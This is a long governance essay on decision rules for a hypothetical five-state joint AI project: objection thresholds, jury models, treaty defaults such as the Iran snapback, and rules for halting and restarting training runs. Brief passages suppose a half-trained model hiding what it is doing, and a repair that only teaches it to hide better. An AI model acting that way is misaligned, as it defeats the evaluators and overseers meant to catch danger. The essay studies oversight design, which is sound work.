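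*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) describes Guttman's 1998 reply to Buchanan and Tullock, which argued that unanimity prevents bad projects but also blocks many that would do more good than harm. If both mistakes matter equally, a simple majority is best in a symmetric setting. In the five-member calculation, three objections is likewise the best threshold when a missed danger is between half as bad and about ten times as bad as a needless halt. A stricter rule is justified only if a missed danger is a good deal worse than that.

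Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) applied the same idea to organisations in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In their hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in their polyarchy any one of several units can approve it. A hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects than a polyarchy but accepts fewer bad ones. A joint AI project that required consensus to scale up but let any single member halt work would use a hierarchy for the first decision and a polyarchy for the second.

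*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents who all want the common good and can each undertake an initiative without the others. If they all follow their own judgment, somebody will undertake it more often than is best, since one agent who overrates it is enough. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

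The curse is a good reason to require wide agreement before a scaling step, because otherwise the most optimistic member could start a run alone. It also counts against the single-member halt, because the member that stops the run is the most pessimistic one, and the four others have reviewed the step and let it pass. The ratio of 220 wrong objections to one right one measures the strength of the curse in this example.

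Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone. If D followed it, then before objecting D would ask why A, B, C and E had seen nothing wrong. The question is sensible, but making it a general rule against lone objections would be a mistake, because the project can usually recover from a short halt. The historical case for conformity is also weak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the principle, points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support it.

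### How safety engineers count alarms

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants and nuclear reactors choose how many sensors must raise an alarm before the plant shuts down. Under one-out-of-two (1oo2) logic, either of two sensors can trigger the shutdown, while two-out-of-three (2oo3) logic requires alarms from at least two of three sensors.

Suppose sensors fail independently, and each misses a dangerous pressure 1 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time. A 1oo2 system, in which either of two sensors can shut the plant down, misses 0.01 percent of dangers and shuts the plant down needlessly 2 percent of the time. With 2oo3, which requires two of three sensors to agree, both figures are 0.03 percent. Moving to 2oo3 therefore triples the misses from a very low base and cuts false alarms by a factor of 67. It also lets technicians test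 one sensor while the other two keep monitoring. Engineers tend to choose 2oo3 where an unnecessary shutdown is expensive or risky, and 1oo2 where a shutdown is cheap.

Waiting for two alarms works less well in a joint project if its members are unreliable judges. With three members who each catch 70 percent of dangers and wrongly object to 10 percent of safe steps, the 2oo3 rule misses 22 percent of dangers. Two such members under a 1oo2 rule miss 9 percent. Requiring a second alarm adds few missed dangers only when each member rarely misses one.

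Engineers can also estimate failure rates from tests and maintenance records, but nobody has such records for governments that judge frontier AI. Engineers' search for common causes of failure is easier to apply to an AI project. Three sensors on one blocked pipe will all give the same wrong reading, so designers use separate pipes and different types of sensor. The project's members could likewise give each evaluator separate access to the model and ask each to run different tests.

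### Members who set aside their own warning

The calculations so far assume that a member that sees a warning always objects. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) questioned the same assumption about juries. In its model, the jurors all want the right verdict, each has a private and imperfect clue, and a conviction requires every vote. So a juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who realizes this may conclude that, in that case, the others have seen signs of guilt and the juror's own clue of innocence is probably misleading. The juror then votes to convict despite the clue.

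If many jurors reason like this, their votes reveal less about what they know. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that requiring unanimity can then produce high rates of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal. Wrongful conviction may become more likely as the jury grows.

In the AI project, approving a step corresponds to voting to convict, and a dangerous step to an innocent defendant. Suppose D sees a warning and the members agree that a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless halt. Under consensus, D's objection changes the outcome only if the other four approve. If those four have voted honestly, the odds are 220 to 1 that the step is safe, so D does better by keeping quiet. But if every member with a warning kept quiet, the others' approval would be no evidence of safety, and D should object after all.

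The stable result lies in between, with each member that sees a warning objecting about 61 percent of the time. Consensus then misses 6.0 percent of dangers and halts 27 percent of safe steps. Requiring two objections to stop is better on both measures, missing 3.1 percent of dangers and halting 8.1 percent of safe steps. Members also have no reason to hide a warning under that rule. An objection matters only if exactly one other member objects, and two warnings among five members raise the chance of danger to 8.7 percent, which at this cost ratio is high enough to justify stopping.

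With fifteen members under consensus, each member that sees a warning objects only 22 percent of the time, and the share of missed dangers rises to 8.5 percent. Tripling the number of possible objectors makes the project less safe because each member relies more on the others. The problem disappears if a missed danger is worse than a needless halt by more than the break-even ratio, because even a lone warning is then worth acting on. Honest voting under consensus therefore depends on the members believing that a missed danger is hundreds of times worse.

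These results assume that the members vote once, without talking beforehand. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) adds communication and mistrials to the model, and finds that jurors then often have good reason to vote honestly and that unanimity can produce fewer errors than other rules. Both additions fit an AI project. An objection would usually lead to more tests, much as a hung jury leads to a new trial, and the members would compare findings before voting. D would report a warning, the others would report none, and all five would know that there was only one. If they agreed on how bad each kind of error would be, they would then agree on what to do, whatever the voting threshold.

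The formal threshold therefore matters most when members disagree about the costs. Under consensus, the decision rests with the member that fears a missed danger most, or minds a delay least. Such disagreements also make the discussion less candid. If B badly wants the run and knows that one objection would stop it, B has a reason to play down its own worrying results. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, reports Feddersen's later view that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. But a lower threshold can also cut discussion short, since a group that needs only three votes can stop talking as soon as it has them.

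Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Each participant received a clue that was right 70 percent of the time. Under unanimity without discussion, the theory predicts that participants whose clue indicates innocence will vote to convict 31 percent of the time in groups of three and 65 percent of the time in groups of six. The actual rates were about 36 and 48 percent. People with little at stake evidently do vote to go ahead despite their own evidence against it, and do so more often in larger groups.

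In the groups of six, however, volunteers with a clue of innocence voted to convict less often than the theory predicts. At the observed rates, if everyone with a clue of guilt voted to convict, groups of three would wrongly convict in about 17 percent of innocent cases and groups of six in about 7 percent. The theory predicts a rise from 14 to 19 percent. Guarnaschelli and colleagues also found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. Consensus probably loses some warnings, but this experiment gives no reason to think that a majority vote would catch more dangers. Government delegates may behave more strategically than laboratory volunteers, since they have instructions and advisers.

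### Voting again as evidence arrives

A stopping threshold that looks reasonable for a single vote may be unworkable when members can object throughout a training run, because each review gives them another chance to object wrongly. If they review a safe run ten times and each review can produce new false alarms, a rule that lets any one member halt the run will stop it at least once with probability 99.5 percent. The probability is 57 percent if stopping takes two objections and 8 percent if it takes three.

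Repeated reviews also catch more dangers. If the project reviews a step twice, with new evidence the second time, and two objections at either review stop the step, the project misses 0.09 percent of dangers and halts 16 percent of safe steps. A single review where any one member can halt the step misses more dangers and halts more safe steps. So the members could review the work more often instead of making it easier to stop, but only if no irreversible harm can happen between reviews.

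Messner and Polborn studied voters who can adopt an irreversible project now or wait one period and learn how it will affect them. In their main case, a simple majority is the best rule if the voters cannot wait. If they can, the best rule requires between about 64 and 67 percent of the votes. For five voters that means four, so a lone objector could not block the project. When voters can wait, a simple majority is the worst rule, even worse than unanimity, so setting the threshold too high does less harm than setting it too low. This gives some support to requiring more than a simple majority for irreversible steps, but not to requiring unanimity.

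Messner and Polborn also found that being able to wait can make a group worse off. With seven or more voters, a group that must decide once and for all does better on average than one that can wait, even if the group that can wait uses the best rule. The landowner with the forest could not lose by waiting because she would still control the decision later, but a voter who waits may be outvoted.

This result applies only partly to AI. In Messner and Polborn's model, voters disagree because some gain from the project and others lose, which fits a dispute about jobs or exports better than one about a shared catastrophe. When voters can cancel a project, cancelling takes the same supermajority as starting, so Messner and Polborn did not test a rule that makes stopping easier than starting.

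The model in Strulovici's *Learning While Voting* (2009) is closer to a project that its members can stop at any time. Voters choose continually between a safe policy and a risky one, and learn who benefits from the risky one only by trying it. Each voter fears losing from the risky policy while a majority of winners keeps it going, but also fears benefiting from it and then seeing the others abandon it. If continuing requires unanimity, as it does when any single member can stop the project, no loser can be trapped, but winners are more likely to see the policy abandoned. Strulovici shows that no fixed voting threshold is best in all circumstances.

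His own solution is to raise the vote threshold for continuing the policy the longer it runs, because a good policy should have produced more winners by then. The members have to fix the schedule at the start, because otherwise whoever holds power at the time will choose a new threshold that suits them.

That schedule applies when good news arrives in bursts and a lack of news is discouraging. A dangerous training run looks more like another case that Strulovici considers, in which any news is of a catastrophe and a quiet period makes everyone more confident. Voters who have not yet been harmed may then carry on for too long, because they ignore those who have. A project might still want to make stopping easier as a run goes on, but the reason would be that the system is becoming more capable.

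The most useful result for choosing separate thresholds is that an easy stop can make members more willing to start. In Strulovici's model, voters under majority rule may refuse a risky policy that is better on average than the safe one, because they fear losing control of it. This refusal cannot happen if continuing requires unanimity. Members that know they can stop a run later may therefore accept a lower threshold for starting it.

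Bowen and Anesi, in *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules*, found that when no member has a veto, a committee can experiment as much as it should if its members can share even a little of the gains. When some members have a veto, that share must be large enough. A project that lets any member stop a run may therefore need more generous benefit sharing, which the members should agree on before anyone has a run to hold up.

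The other is a laboratory test of Strulovici's theory, *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020). In the version tested, groups should do best under a rule that prevents them from voting halfway through, because a majority may abandon a good policy too soon. But *Collective experimentation* reports that groups did better under simple majority with votes along the way. This is mild evidence against locking members into a run once they have approved it.

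For the five states, a reasonable starting point would be to let four members approve an ordinary training run, require consensus to publish a model's weights, and let any one member halt a run for two weeks. The members would have to limit how often each of them could use that halt. Otherwise D could lose the vote to start a run by four to one, halt the run immediately, and renew the halt every two weeks, so that every run would in effect need consensus.

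## Setting what happens when members do not agree

Under consensus, the default stands if any member objects to changing it. If approval for the five states' training run lapses on 30 June unless the members renew it, D can end the run by objecting to renewal. If the approval lasts until the members withdraw it, B can keep the run going by objecting to withdrawal, even if the other four have come to think the run dangerous.

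More generally, if *k* of *n* members must agree to a change, then *n* − *k* + 1 members can prevent it. Under a simple majority of the five states, three are needed either to make a change or to prevent it, so the default matters only when a state abstains or is absent. Projects that want consensus have the most reason to choose their defaults carefully, because a single member can keep the default in place.

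### Who gains from each default

Suppose that B is eager to go on, D is worried, and any change to the default needs consensus.

| | Lapses unless the members renew it | Lasts until the members end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Permission**, such as approval for a training run | D gains power. One refusal to renew stops the run. | B gains power. One refusal to revoke keeps the run going. |
| **Restriction**, such as a cap on computing power | B gains power. One refusal to renew removes the cap. | D gains power. One refusal to lift keeps the cap. |

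Expiry dates make an agreement more cautious when they apply to permissions, but less cautious when they apply to restrictions. If drafters gave every clause the same one-year expiry, perhaps to make the agreement easier to defend at home, D could end the training runs and B could end the caps by refusing to renew them.

The default can matter far more than the members' opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has five members, and that at each quarterly meeting each member is content with the run with probability 0.95, independently of the others and of its own earlier views. If the members must renew the approval by consensus every quarter, the run survives four renewals with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If the approval lasts until they revoke it by consensus, the run stops only when all five want to stop at the same meeting, which has about a one in 800,000 chance of happening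 within a year. Real governments influence one another and seldom change their minds every quarter, so the true gap would be smaller, but probably still large.

Frequent renewals have a drawback of their own, because each one gives every member a chance to bargain, as happened with the EU's sanctions renewals and the UN's renewals of aid to Syria.

A halt is also a restriction. The two-week halt suggested for the five states ends automatically, so D cannot delay the run further without acting again. If a halt lasted until every member agreed to lift it, D could stop the run for as long as it liked.

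### Two inspection rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the rules. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Executive Council members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. They may block it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The Council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state can vote, and the Council's discussions must not delay the inspection.

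The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default. According to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), an unofficial copy of the text, an on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour within 96 hours of the request. The treaty's Executive Council would have 51 members, so if 22 of them vote no, abstain or are absent, the inspection does not go ahead.

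Suppose 20 members of each council want an inspection and everyone else abstains. The chemical weapons inspection would go ahead, but the nuclear test inspection would not. A state that wants to avoid offending the accused can abstain under either treaty, but its abstention helps the accuser under the chemical weapons treaty and the accused under the nuclear test treaty.

These rules become more extreme in a small group. If D asked for an inspection of B's data centre under the chemical weapons rule, blocking it would take three quarters of all five members, which means four votes. B and D could not vote, so the other three could never block the inspection. The nuclear test rule requires about 59 percent of members to approve an inspection, which means three of the five. B and D again could not vote, so A, C and E would all have to approve, and any one of them could block the inspection by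 abstaining. Anyone who borrows either clause for a small project should first count the eligible voters.

There is little practical experience with either rule. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection, and the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. The lack of challenge inspections suggests that governments may hesitate to use a power even when others can hardly block it, perhaps because using it amounts to a public accusation. Members of a joint AI project could hesitate to use a single-member halt for the same reason.

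The test-ban treaty also sets defaults for an inspection that has already begun. In the text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's preparatory organisation, what happens when members do not agree depends on which decision they are making.

| Decision | What happens without enough votes | Votes needed to change that, out of 51 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start an inspection | No inspection | 30 in favour |
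| Continue after a progress report, due within 25 days | It continues | 26 against |
| Drill at the site | No drilling | 26 in favour |
| Go on beyond 60 days, for up to 70 more | The inspection ends | 26 in favour |
| End early because the inspectors recommend it | The inspection ends | 34 against |

Inspectors can carry on with what the Council has approved, but they must ask again before doing something more intrusive or staying longer. If they recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two thirds of the Council votes to continue. An AI project could copy these rules fairly directly. A training run would continue within its approved limits, a larger run would need a new vote, and if the project's own evaluators recommended stopping, the run would stop unless four of the five members voted to continue. Unlike an inspection, though, a training run may become more dangerous as it proceeds,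 so cautious members might want it to stop by default at agreed checkpoints.

### The reverse veto

A substantive resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine votes from its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A veto can prolong action as well as prevent it. In *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993), the international lawyer David Caron described a "reverse veto", by which a permanent member prevents the Council from ending something it has already begun.

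The sanctions the Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, and the main trade sanctions stayed in place until 2003. Caron suggested that the resolution creating a measure could also set a different voting rule for ending it. Members usually find it easier to agree on such a rule at the start, before they know who will want to stop and who will want to go on.

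### How the Iran snapback worked

In 2015 negotiators used the reverse veto deliberately. Iran had agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China might veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously, therefore made the return of the old sanctions the default. United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the procedure, which diplomats call the snapback:

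1. Any state that participates in the deal can notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the provisions of six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The state that gave notice can prevent this by reporting that the issue has been resolved.

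France, the United Kingdom or the United States could each give notice and then veto the resolution to continue sanctions relief, so any one of them could restore the sanctions alone. Germany could also give notice, but it had no veto and needed other states to defeat the resolution. Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions because no vote was required to restore them.

The same resolution had the opposite default for some nuclear-related trade with Iran. If the commission that oversaw the deal recommended a sale, the sale counted as approved unless the Council adopted a resolution to reject it within five working days. Any permanent member could therefore protect a sale by vetoing the rejection. The negotiators evidently chose a default for each decision separately.

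Unless the sanctions had already returned, Resolution 2231 would also expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue. A government unsure whether to use the snapback had to decide before then.

The United States tried to use the snapback mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Most Security Council members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. The resolution had no procedure for deciding whether a state that had left the deal was still a participant.

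France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, Russia objected that they had skipped the deal's own procedure for settling disputes, and South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced the required draft on 8 September. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations record.

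A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the relief until 18 April 2026 to leave time for diplomacy. The United Nations recorded the same result, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

The default clearly mattered here. If restoring the sanctions had required a new resolution, the nine states that voted against relief would have had just enough votes to pass one, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. The power of a single member did not decide the outcome, because only four states supported continued relief and it would have failed even if nobody had a veto. The case is good evidence that a default can bypass a veto, but weaker evidence about what happens when one state overrides the other fourteen.

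### Russia and China refuse to accept the result

Russia and China maintain that the three European states had no right to trigger the snapback and that Resolution 2231 expired in full on 18 October 2025. Most other Council members consider the sanctions valid. They also believe the snapback restored the committee that supervises the sanctions and the panel of experts that investigates violations, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) explains.

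The sanctions returned without a vote, but the committee and the panel could not work without further agreement. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the members could not agree on a chair for the committee, which adopts its reports by consensus. In March, Russia and China objected to a report on the committee's work that the United States had drafted as Council president. In April, they apparently also opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the panel.

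They were less successful at preventing discussion. Russia repeatedly challenged the Council's agenda and lost by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The Council could therefore discuss the sanctions even though its committee could not supervise them.

The expert panel also had an expiry date, 26 September 2026, while the committee has no fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). On 17 September eleven members voted to renew the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. The Council had already gone a year without a working panel because appointing the experts required consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

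The Iran sanctions contain both kinds of default. One Western veto can keep the sanctions in place because they last until the Council lifts them, but the panel needed renewal, so one Russian or Chinese veto could end it.

The sanctions were still in effect in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise the development of ballistic missiles. But Russia and China do not recognise them, and no UN panel is investigating violations. The United States said it would turn to appointing a committee chair and updating the list of targets, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported. By 1 October it was also seeking a new multilateral monitoring body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for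 new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Supporters of the sanctions have a precedent in the monitoring team that followed after a Russian veto closed the UN's North Korea panel in 2024.

It is hard to tell how much the disputed sanctions have affected Iran's behaviour, because Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the snapback, and began further strikes in February 2026. International inspectors also cannot verify the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

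An AI project could have the same weakness. Suppose a run stops automatically if the evaluators report a certain danger, but appointing evaluators requires consensus. B could block the appointments, and then nobody could write the report. The founders could avoid this by appointing the evaluators before the first run and keeping them in office until the members agree on successors. They should also specify who can trigger the rule and what steps must come first, because the losing side will probably challenge the procedure, as Russia did.

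### Making a recommendation hard to reject

The World Trade Organization has a default that is even harder to overturn. Under the earlier world trade agreement, the GATT, a panel's ruling in a dispute needed consensus, so the losing country could block it. Since 1995, WTO members have adopted a panel's report unless they all agree to reject it or one side appeals. Under this rule, known as negative consensus, adoption is practically automatic because rejecting a report requires the winning country's agreement. The fix suggested earlier for the MIRI draft, letting a pause stand unless both Council members vote to lift it, would be negative consensus with two voters.

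In the five-state project, a pause recommended by the evaluators could take effect unless all five members rejected it. D could then keep the pause in force by itself, but could not start one without the evaluators. This partly solves the problem of the mistaken lone objector. In the earlier calculation, the odds were about 220 to 1 that a step was safe if only one member objected. If the evaluators are as accurate as a member and judge independently, their warning lowers those odds to about 31 to 1. Acting on D's objection is then worthwhile if a missed danger is more than 31 times as bad as a needless halt.

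But the WTO has had a similar problem to the Iran sanctions committee. It still needs ordinary consensus to appoint judges to its Appellate Body, and the United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear new cases. A country that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the ruling pending indefinitely.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep seabed beyond national waters, makes rejection hard without requiring everyone to agree. Under a 1994 agreement, once its expert commission recommends a mining plan, the 36-member Council can disapprove it only with two thirds of the votes cast and a majority in each of four groups of states. Three of these groups have only four members each, so two states in any one of them can prevent a rejection. If the Council makes no decision, normally within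 60 days, the plan passes.

This rule gives mining companies some protection from political obstruction. If it were used for scaling steps, a run could go ahead on the experts' approval unless most members actively opposed it, which would suit B much better than D. The same mechanism could also protect a recommended halt. Either way, members would have a strong reason to compete for influence over the experts, whose recommendation would set the default.

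### The choices a drafter must write down

If an agreement has no terms for ending, general treaty law applies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a treaty to end by the consent of all its parties. A cap on computing power in such a treaty would normally last until all five states agreed to drop it, which would suit D, and a general permission to train models would last just as long, which would suit B. Drafters should therefore state the default for each kind of decision. A cautious project could let approvals for scaling steps expire, keep caps in place until they are lifted, and give any halt called by a single member an end date so that one objection does not become a permanent veto.

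**Expiry dates** are simple to verify, and Finke thinks a fixed limit followed by a vote on extension could work as a stopgap while the parties develop better conditions. But developers who expect a restriction to end can spend the waiting time preparing to move quickly afterwards, and lobbyists can organise around the date. When a permission is due to expire, engineers may rush to finish before the deadline, or members may renew it without a proper review because they don't want the chips to sit idle. It may be better for an approval to expire after the run has used a stated amount of computation, with a calendar date as a backstop. Expiring permissions on the chips themselves could enforce this.

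The right notice period depends on what a member is giving notice of. Finke recommends four months for leaving an international agreement that limits AI. This figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the rival was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that earlier researchers analysed.

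A joint project might need a longer notice period for withdrawal, because if A left, the others would have to replace 40 percent of the budget. An emergency halt should need hours of notice at most. The agreement also has to specify whether a departing member keeps its vote. Otherwise D could announce that it was leaving and spend the next four months blocking the project.

The hardest terms to define are probably **continuing and scaling**, because the two may have different defaults. Suppose the members approve a run with ten times the previous computing power, and halfway through the engineers ask for another 20 percent. B will call this continuing the approved run, while D will call it a scaling step that needs a new vote. A limit on computation would settle that dispute, but Finke points out that better data and algorithms would still improve AI systems under such a limit.

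An approval could therefore list the permitted amount of computation, the main training methods and the capability test scores above which further work counts as scaling. The members would also need a way to classify changes that nobody foresaw. They could let the evaluators decide, allow four of the five members to overrule the decision, and suspend training until the evaluators have decided.

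## Deciding when a halt ends

The power that a single-member halt gives D depends mostly on who can restart the work. If the halt expires after two weeks, it only delays the work. If it lasts until all five states agree to resume, D can make it permanent by withholding its own vote. The rule for starting runs then hardly matters, because D can stop a run even after losing the vote to start it.

### Four restart rules and two alarms

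Suppose again that evaluators suspect the half-trained successor of hiding what it is doing, and D halts the run. A faulty test may have caused a false alarm. Or the alarm may be real, and the engineers' first repair may only have taught the system to hide better. Nobody knows which at the time, so the members need a restart rule that works in both cases.

To compare the rules, we assume that every member reviews the evidence once more, with the same made-up accuracy rates as before. Each member sees a warning in 70 percent of dangerous cases and 10 percent of safe ones, independently of the other members and of its own earlier view.

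| Who ends the halt | Chance that work resumes after a false alarm | Chance that work resumes after a real alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D alone | 90% | 30% |
| Nobody, it expires unless another member seconds it | 66% | 0.8% |
| A majority of the five | 99% | 16% |
| All five together | 59% | 0.2% |

Letting D alone lift the halt does worse than a majority vote in both cases, because the outcome depends on one member's judgment. A, which supplies much of the money, also has to pressure only one state. If D gives way, the other members can protect themselves by calling their own halts. AI companies that slow themselves down are in D's position, because each decides for itself when to speed up again. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety.

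A halt that expires unless another member seconds it works like the two-objection rule, except that the first objection stops work for two weeks. Most false alarms delay the project by only those two weeks. The rule is weaker against subtle dangers. If each of the other four members has only a 45 percent chance of seeing the problem, nobody seconds the halt in 9 percent of real alarms. The halt also has to last long enough for the tests to finish. If they take three weeks, a two-week halt expires before the results are in.

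A majority vote clears false alarms fastest, but it becomes dangerous if members can keep asking for another vote. After four independent reviews, there is a 51 percent chance that a majority would have restarted a dangerous run. Members who choose this rule should therefore allow a new vote only when there is new evidence. An expert panel could replace the majority, but a panel that is only as accurate as one member gives the same results as leaving the decision to D. The panel needs to be better informed than the governments, or harder to pressure.

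Requiring all five to agree looks good on these assumptions. After four reviews, it would have ended 97 percent of halts caused by false alarms and only 1 percent of those caused by real ones. But the calculation assumes that D considers the evidence with an open mind at each review. If D opposes any run of this size, or wants something in return for its vote, a halt caused by a false alarm will last as long as one caused by a real alarm.

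A reasonable compromise for the five states would be to let D's halt expire after two weeks unless another member seconds it. A seconded halt would continue until four of the five agree to resume. At each review, four members would vote to resume in 92 percent of false alarms and 3 percent of real ones. D could not hold up the run indefinitely without an ally, since the other four could vote to resume.

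### Treaties explain how to leave, not how to finish

Members would argue less about restarting if they had agreed beforehand on relaxation conditions, which are the conditions for loosening a restriction or lifting a halt, but they would find few models to copy. Finke surveyed eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mainly set out how a single state can leave. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, a party could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many parties still do not recognise its withdrawal.

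Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition, ranks them, and grades seven approaches. First, the condition should be accurate, so that the parties meet it only when the risk has fallen, even though companies will try to meet it without reducing the risk. Second, it should preserve the sovereignty of states that change their minds. Third, it should be verifiable, so that everyone can tell whether the parties have met it. Fourth, it should have a successful precedent.

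| Approach | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Expiry on a set date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state may leave if exceptional events occur | Low | High | Low | Medium |
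| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgments, and some look generous. A period without incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, although Finke warns that it is weak evidence that larger systems would be safe. He also warns that someone who wants to keep a restriction could cause incidents on purpose. The most accurate approach, progress in preparedness, covers safety research and society's ability to withstand harm, and is harder to verify.

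Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored joint project among the possible requirements for lifting their ban, along with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse. But Finke points out that such a project would still have to decide when to restrict its own work and when to relax those restrictions.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on training. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The parties would then need to agree to the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

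This postpones the hardest drafting until people know more, which seems wise. But the default is a weakness, because the parties must agree to any extension. A state that wants to resume could apparently reject every proposed condition and wait for the limit to lapse. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the reverse problem, because either the United States or China could refuse to relax the limits even after the danger had passed.

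The same sequence could work for a single halted run, on a much shorter timescale. The evaluators might have ten days to write down what evidence would settle D's worry, and the members would vote on that standard before seeing the results. If the members could not agree, the halt could continue under the evaluators' standard, so neither B nor D would have a reason to stall.

A member that cannot lift a halt may still be able to leave the project, which limits all these rules. Finke based the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre would take 12 months to build, so a longer notice period might be safe if rivals needed a centre that large. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. In the five-state project, A could perhaps continue alone, in which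 case no halt would stop it for much longer than the notice period.

### Who has to prove what

D should not have to prove much to start a short halt, because the purpose of the halt is to find out whether D is right. Extending the halt is harder to justify without evidence. The members can then ask D's side to show that the system is dangerous, or B's side to show that it is safe. Both sides may be unable to do so, and the outcome therefore often depends on which side has the burden of proof.

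Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, disagree over much the same question. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In a sequel in November, he rejected a pause but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and that getting the risk very low would take many years. Lifland would restart research without a deal only if negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing ahead.

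The five states could require B's side to fix the problem that caused the halt, rather than prove that the system is safe in every respect. Nobody can currently prove that, so requiring it would turn almost any halt into a ban. But a repair can remove the warning sign and leave the danger in place, so the members should ask for evidence from tests that the engineers did not use while making the repair.

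With the invented figures, the chance of danger is 8.7 percent when exactly two of the five members see a warning. A clean result from an independent review as accurate as one member divides the odds of danger by three, so the chance falls to about 3.1 percent after one clean review, 1.0 percent after two and 0.35 percent after three. Repeating one test three times would not replace three independent reviews, because it would repeat the same mistakes. Members who think a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless halt should resume after one clean review, while those who put the ratio at 220 should wait for three. Members may therefore disagree about restarting even when they interpret every result the same way.

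### Expert judgment and measurable thresholds

A panel of experts could consider all the evidence, including results that nobody foresaw. But if the members asked the panel for the overall probability of a catastrophe, Finke expects some members to reject the answer, because they weigh unemployment against loss of control differently or are more cautious than the panel. These differences would matter less for narrower questions, such as whether a specific monitoring system would catch a specific kind of deception.

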